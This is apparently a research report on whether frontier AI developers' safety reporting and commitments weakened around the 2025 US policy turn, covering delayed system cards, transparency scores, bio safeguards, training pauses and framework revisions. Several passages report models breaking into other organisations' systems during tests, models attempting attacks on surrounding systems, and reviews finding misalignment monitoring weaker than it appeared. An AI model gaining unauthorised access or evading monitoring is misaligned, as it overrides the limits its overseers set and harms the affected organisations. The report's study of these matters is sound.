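Most of the dates in the table come from the developers' own pages. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Techsoma places the launch of Gemini 2.0 Flash three months before that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of o3 and Claude 4 had reported risk evaluations at release. The release month of Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection that compares developers' cards.

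| Model or product | Released | Card published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2023 | Same month |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 15 April 2025 | About four months |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
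| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | With the release | None |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | With the release | None |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | One day at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

The GPT-4o delay mattered because OpenAI's rules at the time made release depend on a model's risk ratings. People had been using GPT-4o for almost three months before OpenAI published the ratings that justified its release, in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). In OpenAI's defence, outside red-teamers kept working on the model until late June, so a card published in May would have left out some of their findings.

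Deep research is an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. It ran on an early version of o3, then OpenAI's strongest model, which had not yet been released separately. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) offered it first to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) notes that OpenAI published the system card, its safety report on the product, on the day it extended access to its $20 subscribers. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* explains that the company used the time between the two releases for more human and automated testing of selected risks. Staging the release this way was reasonable, but OpenAI could have published its first results at launch and added the rest later. *We're in Deep Research*, a blog post from the month of the launch, called the missing card "strongly against the spirit" of both the White House and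 Seoul commitments.

OpenAI declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A month later, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported OpenAI's further explanation that the model introduced no new kinds of input or output and no new ways of interacting with it. Miranda Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse.

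The wording of the White House promise supports OpenAI, since GPT-4.1 was weaker than the o3 model the company released two days later. But OpenAI had recently published a safety report for o3-mini, which was not its strongest model either. Publishing no report for GPT-4.1 was therefore a step back from the company's earlier practice, even if it broke no promise.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

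That argument was weaker for Google, because it advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said the missing model card broke promises the company had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit.

Google defended itself by saying the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said such releases were meant to gather feedback and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model's safety, according to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Google published the card with a "preview" version in April, two months before general availability and so earlier than Doshi had said it would.

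That definition is hard to accept. Anyone could use the experimental version for free, so the label did nothing to limit misuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card either, and it was already generally available, so its missing card could not be justified by calling it experimental. OpenAI (2025) published a card for GPT-4.5 the same day it released the model as a "research preview" that February.

The Gemini card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted by Kahn in Fortune called it "meager". Google told Kahn that claims it had reneged on its commitments were "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. The first version of the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

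On 29 August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians took up the complaint in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI lists 63 signatories, whom its volunteers had emailed for support. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and argued that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it. They asked the company to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the governments and independent groups that test each model.

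Google replied that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. In April the company had declined to tell Fortune whether the institute was involved in the testing. Google thus disclosed a basic piece of the information that paragraph VIII calls for, but only five months after the model's release and in an email to TIME.

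The charge of secrecy about testers is therefore stronger than the charge of lateness, because the Seoul text gives no standard for lateness. The British government was more cautious than the letter's signatories. In July a minister, Feryal Clark, said the government expected all signatories of the Seoul commitments to stand by them and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with Google and other developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

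The Seoul promises did not depend on US policy, but Google may have felt freer to neglect them once the US government lost interest. Nothing Google said publicly during the dispute suggests this, and its product chief said the company was still working out how best to release models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure openness more broadly, scoring AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Wan and colleagues published the third and latest edition of the scores in December 2025.

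| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers gathered public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | All 14 companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a 17-point fall in the index's average score, which had risen by 21 points under Biden. Much of both changes came from how the researchers built the index, so they are weaker evidence for the government-pressure explanation than they appear.

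Much of the 2024 rise came from the researchers asking companies directly for information. In their submissions, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was simple clarification, such as that a company did not use human labour to create training data.

The researchers then rewrote the test for 2025. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score at 14.

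Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral is French, so the largest fall is hard to attribute to US policy. Anthropic had submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could account for its small loss.

Most indicators also have little to do with safety reports. They cover matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Only ten indicators deal directly with a model's risks and the safeguards trained into it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, a pressure that would have existed under any president.

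The 2025 edition of the index found more openness about the security of model weights than earlier research had. At the end of 2024, most of the companies that Wang and colleagues checked had published nothing adequate on the subject. A year later, eight of the index's 13 companies described their protections. The two groups of companies differ, and some companies disclosed this information in response to the index's request, but the findings would be surprising if companies had simply stopped reporting after the policy turn.

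The fall in cooperation is stronger evidence than the fall in scores, because new indicators could not have directly caused it. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only seven of the 23 invited in late April did. Companies may have lost interest in transparency after the policy turn, or they may have found the first exercise tiresome or unflattering. Those that declined gave various reasons. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

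### Did delays grow after January 2025?

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a delayed safety report from before the policy turn. The 87-day delay ended under Biden, three months before the election and barely a year after OpenAI's promise to the White House. It was nearly four times as long as the delay for deep research or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The case of Gemini 2.0 Flash is harder to interpret. Google launched it without a model card after Trump had won the election but before he took office, and about 12 weeks of the delay came after he took office. Google was either continuing a habit from 2024 or anticipating the new government when it omitted the card, and the policy turn may have made it easier to leave the omission uncorrected. *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) appeared one day before the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that criticism that spring pushed Google to catch up on both.

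Late and missing safety reports became more frequent for a while. Between early February and mid-April 2025, OpenAI and Google released three major products without one, and in July xAI released Grok 4 without one (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The cluster begins two weeks after the revocation. Companies were also releasing models very quickly then, which created more chances to be late. Critics write about missing reports far more often than punctual ones, so we can't use the known cases to estimate the typical delay before or after the revocation.

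OpenAI published system cards on time for GPT-4.5, o3 and ChatGPT agent during the first six months of the new administration, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 4. If lost federal pressure were the main cause of the delays, they should have continued while that pressure was absent. The change that best fits the government-pressure explanation is OpenAI's open refusal to publish a card for GPT-4.1, since in 2024 it had published GPT-4o's card, though late.

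### The cards of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing safety reports earlier and for more models. It issued a card for GPT-5.6 while the model was still in preview and promised an updated version for the general release. Google had taken the opposite position a year earlier. OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two other models in the GPT-6 family, in an appendix to the Astra card, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. In 2025, it had published no such document for GPT-4.1.

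Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for each of its main recent models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but often gives only the date of the latest update. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that date is early enough to rule out a long delay. Free Systems has cards for seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, but gives only the month of each release. California law already required reports on new frontier models by then, so prompt publication in 2026 is weak evidence of what companies would do voluntarily.

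A late card can be better than a punctual one if the developer uses the time for further tests. That was partly true of OpenAI's deep research but much less true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first card was late and thin, although Google published fuller technical reports between April and June. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's reporting for Claude 4 Opus, which was published on time, as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations over 16 pages.

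The Astra card runs to about 28,000 words and came out with the model. Publishing it that early had a small drawback, because OpenAI revised it several times that month and people who read it only on launch day would have missed the changes. OpenAI corrected health test results that a misconfiguration had distorted, and added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

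## Practices that became stricter after January 2025

Frontier developers tightened some safety practices after the policy turn, even though no federal rule required them to. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their leading models' safeguards against biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful model from the public, and both companies paused some training after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. But the models became more dangerous over these two years, and the new safeguards had serious gaps.

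### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic's framework groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, the company released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which is meant to withstand sophisticated non-government attackers. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that block a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

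Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because its framework required them unless the company could establish that a model was well below the relevant capability threshold, which it had not yet done. It had not determined that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had started preparing while its most recent model still didn't need the new safeguards. The framework seems to have worked as designed in this case.

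OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk, a classification for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was taking a precaution. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision in its *Risky Business*.

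The agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, but OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the High classification. So OpenAI had either become more cautious by July or not been cautious enough in April. It later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

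Both companies also had commercial reasons to prevent misuse, since a developer whose chatbot helped someone start an epidemic could face ruinous lawsuits. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strong biological safeguards. Amodei said the company had seen worrying results in trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. He described the safeguards as commercially costly.

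These cases are weaker evidence against the government-pressure explanation than they appear. Anthropic had committed to ASL-3 before the policy turn, when federal regulation still seemed likely, so it may have been keeping a promise it would not have made in 2025. Biological weapons remained a priority for CAISI under Trump, so a developer trying to please the administration might have dropped its work on persuasion and kept its work on biology, as OpenAI did. OpenAI could also have made that choice because a biological attack might kill far more people.

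Anthropic's new safeguard classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that vetted them lacked adequate screening. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so finding suspicious conversations required going back to the raw transcripts.

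After Anthropic discovered the problem, it used a Claude model to search the transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considered it very unlikely that the problem had raised real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. Anthropic disclosed all this in its August 2026 risk report.

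### Cross-testing and the limited release of Mythos

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge. Each company relaxed some safeguards so the other could run its own tests, and both published their findings that August. No law required this, and commercial rivalry alone would not lead a company to let a competitor look for faults in its models. But the models were already public, so the exercise could not delay their launch and was probably a small burden.

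The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview cost more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, said that the company was offering the model to a small set of customers and not to the general public. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity, so general access could have brought in a lot of money. Amodei included the delay in his list of costly safety decisions. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

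The risk update covers the risk that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, which Anthropic rated as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It leaves out deliberate misuse, so it does not explain the restriction. The danger of misuse in cyberattacks is a more likely reason for the limited release. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for software flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in a month, and an attacker with similar tools could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them.

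The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work, often with little human involvement. The Next Web reports that a few contractors also obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview was accessible with the key for about two weeks, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

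### The training pauses of August 2026

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had found its unreleased Astra model to be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI did pause that summer, but its own posts describe a more complicated sequence of events than a safety framework stopping a dangerous model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
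| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical and pauses Astra work that falls short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
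| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The two-week pause followed the break-in, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only after training had resumed. In response to the preliminary finding of 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced controls such as isolated test environments and closer monitoring, and the company stopped only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. That is arguably consistent with its framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

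The framework may still have taken effect too late. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models involved in the break-in might already have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time, only High. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the break-in it had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools, concentrating instead on the runs it considered riskiest.

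OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new rules added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It did so even though it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that February. From April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

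Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, so they had a commercial reason to reassure investors that their models were under control. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Steven Adler welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

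The pauses are weaker evidence about the policy turn than the safeguards of 2025, because government pressure had partly returned by the time of the pauses. The voluntary federal review scheme was two months old when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily" informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI may have acted partly to avoid stricter rules, although the break-in alone gave it ample reason to slow the release.

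### Risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic also began publishing risk reports, in which it presents evidence and arguments about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. It released a pilot in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for duties that might later arise under Anthropic's framework. METR (2025) saw unredacted drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, and both documents were revised several times as a result. Under Biden, the federal government had not asked for this much openness about misalignment.

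The reviews became quite critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

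METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026), is the most important for judging the new safeguards. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

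The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next review, in November, which covered automated research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

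Anthropic had meanwhile changed some of its thresholds, including the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. That threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but said they did not meet the new definition. A company can therefore publish more about a risk while making it harder for that risk to trigger stronger safeguards.

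### Whether safeguards kept up with the models

Anthropic's ratings suggest that the risk from misalignment grew even as the company added safeguards. It rated the risk as very low in October 2025 and February 2026 and as very low but higher than before in April, then raised the rating to low in August. The August change is uncertain evidence of greater risk, because Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty after recent incidents.

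OpenAI's tests of Astra show improvement in some safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra is also much better at cyberattacks, so each harmful request it fulfills could do more damage.

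Outside scrutiny of models in internal use also came late. OpenAI was using GPT-5 widely in-house before outside testers had finished evaluating it, and the July 2026 break-in happened during an internal test.

The illustrative model of testing time can show how safeguards might grow and still fall behind the danger. In this example, a new AI model is more dangerous, so H, the developer's expected loss if an untested model caused harm, rises from 40 to 140. The other numbers keep their initial values, except that G, the expected government penalty, falls from 60 to 10 in the last row. The final column shows how much of H remains after testing.

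| Scenario | Best testing time | Expected loss from harm after testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 4.6 weeks | 4.0 |
| More dangerous model, same government pressure | 6.0 weeks | 7.0 |
| More dangerous model, weaker government pressure | 5.4 weeks | 9.3 |

With weaker government pressure, the developer tests the new model for about four days less than it would have under the old pressure. It still tests the new model for longer than it tested the old one, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that it had become more careful. The expected loss more than doubles, but over half of the increase comes from the new model being more dangerous and would have happened even under the old pressure.

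Developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 and 2026, but the policy turn could still have had an effect, because they might have added even more if they had still expected federal regulation. A growing gap between safeguards and capabilities would not prove such an effect, since more capable models would have been harder to make safe under any president.

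## Safety commitments that weakened during 2024

Leading developers broke or loosened several safety commitments in 2024, while Biden was president and the federal reporting duty was in force. The 2025 policy turn therefore cannot be the only reason developers loosen their safety practices. But developers also took on new commitments in 2024, mostly at governments' request.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Direction |
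| --- | --- | --- |
| January | OpenAI drops its blanket ban on military use | Looser |
| April | Politico reports that most leading developers are not giving the British institute access to models before release | Slow to deliver |
| 17 May | News emerges that OpenAI has dissolved its Superalignment team | Looser |
| 17 May | Google DeepMind publishes its first safety framework | Stricter |
| 21 May | Sixteen organisations make the Seoul commitments | Stricter |
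| June | Anthropic lets selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence | Looser |
| 29 August | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute | Stricter |
| 15 October | Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect | Mixed, mostly looser |
| 23 October | The head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team announces that he is leaving and that the team is closing | Looser |
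| 4 November | Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors | Looser |

### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. Executives also repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips.

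The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. In 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker put the team's actual share at 1–2% of the company's computing power (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*), based on four people who had worked on the team or closely with it.

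The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the 1–2% was a share of a larger total, because OpenAI kept buying chips. If its computing power had tripled, for example, 5% of the 2023 stock would have been less than 2% of the new total, and OpenAI could have argued that it was on schedule. But OpenAI apparently didn't believe that it was. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained about the shortage, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

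Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team's first days. Neither account has much to do with federal policy, and Biden had signed his executive order less than three weeks before the board crisis.

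Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned on 15 May. On 17 May he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. About 25 people moved to other jobs in the company.

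Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would focus on testing the models it was building and do less theoretical work on future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but OpenAI had launched GPT-4o that same week after only about a week of final tests.

OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it, so public criticism may understate how many departing staff were unhappy. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.

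A former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person, had left the company by August, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). In October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left, and his colleagues moved to other teams.

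### Access for governments and military use

Companies were slow to give the British AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several developers had backed government testing of new models, but they disagreed with officials about how much they had committed to. Access had improved by autumn 2024, when the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

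Google DeepMind published its first safety framework four days before the Seoul commitments and nine months before the deadline they set. The framework made promises the company had not made before. It defined capability thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the company aimed to have it working by early 2025.

The military changes are the weakest evidence of a decline in safety. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Anthropic made an exception for lawful foreign intelligence work by agencies it had chosen but kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. Meta went further and exempted the US government and contractors such as Lockheed Martin from its ban on military use.

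None of these rules concerned testing for catastrophic risks. The Biden administration also issued a national security memorandum, eleven days before Meta's announcement, saying it wanted the military and intelligence agencies to use more AI. In this area, then, federal pressure pushed developers to relax their rules.

### Anthropic's October 2024 revision

Anthropic had the oldest safety framework, which centred on a commitment to pause. The company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. The table compares three provisions of the original framework (Anthropic, 2023) with the version that replaced it thirteen months later. "Effective compute" is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

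| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary measures that give the same assurance; if none exist, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
| Full tests for dangerous abilities | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After a fourfold increase, or after six months of other improvements |
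| Rivals have dangerous models | "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous | May justify lower safeguards |

Anthropic narrowed its pause commitment. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's own account of the revision and presents it as a leading example of an unannounced weakening. The new text still committed the company to stop training a model that became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. But it dropped a promise to manage the company's "plans and finances" to support a pause. Anthropic now promised only to warn its internal stakeholders that pauses were possible and to rehearse for them. Without a budget for a pause, the company would find it harder to carry one out.

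Anthropic's reversal on competitors was clearer. In 2023 it had explicitly ruled out relaxing its standards in response to other companies' dangerous models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The competitor clause of October 2024 allowed it to relax them for that reason.

Anthropic also removed a safety margin. Under the original policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. Because the company tested after every fourfold increase, it should have had a warning before any model reached that level. The new policy replaced this margin with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

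Anthropic also changed its policy on models that can act on their own. Previously, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Under the new policy, a similar level of ability was only a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first chosen required ASL-3 protection. It also added a new threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

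Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) attributes the revision to a year of experience, and the company gave details. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the original:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- It left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
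- It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin.

These lessons are more specific than any OpenAI offered for its revision six months later, and they make learning from experience a plausible explanation for only part of the change. Missing a deadline by three days doesn't obviously justify doubling the time allowed, and none of the lessons concerns rivals' conduct or paying for a pause.

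Some commitments also became stricter. Anthropic promised to have outsiders review its compliance about once a year, and to tell the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. Staff could now report violations anonymously, which the first policy had put off until the company reached ASL-3. Five months after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns.

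Even so, Zhu counted far more weakenings than strengthenings in this revision. But Anthropic was relatively open about the weakenings. Its changelog did not identify 45% of them, compared with 60% of the strengthenings. In the other seven revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu found that weakenings were more likely than strengthenings to go unidentified.

### How well companies kept their White House promises

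Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, in which companies averaged 53%, is the broadest check on developers' conduct just before the 2025 policy turn. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so the press reports about the Superalignment team could not lower OpenAI's score.

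| Commitment or group | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images (best area) | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights (worst area) | 17% |
| All commitments, six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| All commitments, ten other companies | 41% |

The best result, for labelling, is partly an artefact of the scoring, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The other eight still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

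Wang and colleagues give two averages for the lowest-scoring area, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure must be closer, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

The overall average of 53% understates the frontier developers' scores because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 67%. xAI was not in the study because it had never signed the commitments.

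Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US institute. No company would have met this indicator before August 2024. On this measure, developers were doing more at the end of Biden's term than a year earlier.

The study cannot show a decline during 2024, because it has no earlier scores for comparison. To learn whether the policy turn affected safety practices, researchers would have to score the same companies again with evidence from the end of 2025.

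### What an earlier decline can show

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team and rushed its tests of GPT-4o months before the 2024 election, so the 2025 policy turn cannot have caused either. Federal pressure for safety was growing at the time and did not prevent these failures, so weaker pressure is unlikely to be the only cause of similar failures in 2025.

The weakening of commitments during 2024 doesn't show that the trend would have continued at the same pace without the policy turn. A slow decline could have sped up after the turn. There were too few framework revisions before January 2025 to measure the earlier pace. Comparing the number of weakened commitments in each year wouldn't settle the matter either, because there were many more frameworks to revise in 2025 than in 2024. The number could have risen even if developers had become no more willing to weaken their commitments.

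The commitments that developers added in 2024 were mostly ones governments had requested, such as safety frameworks and access for official testers. Some of the commitments they dropped had terms that no government had set, including the computing power promised to Superalignment and the details of Anthropic's test schedule. One would expect this pattern if government pressure worked only on the practices officials asked about. GPT-4o is the main exception, because its short tests and late system card involved practices the White House had specifically requested.

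### Did developers see the turn coming?

Companies could have reacted to the policy turn before it happened. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI as early as December 2023, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. A developer that thought Trump would win had less reason to prepare for federal rules.

The illustrative model of testing time shows how this would affect a comparison between 2024 and 2025. If the developer gives Trump a 50% chance of winning and expects his victory to cut the government penalty, G, from 60 to 10, its expected penalty is 35.

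| Stage | Expected penalty G | Best testing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody expects a change of policy | 60 | 4.6 weeks |
| Trump has a 50% chance of winning | 35 | 4.0 weeks |
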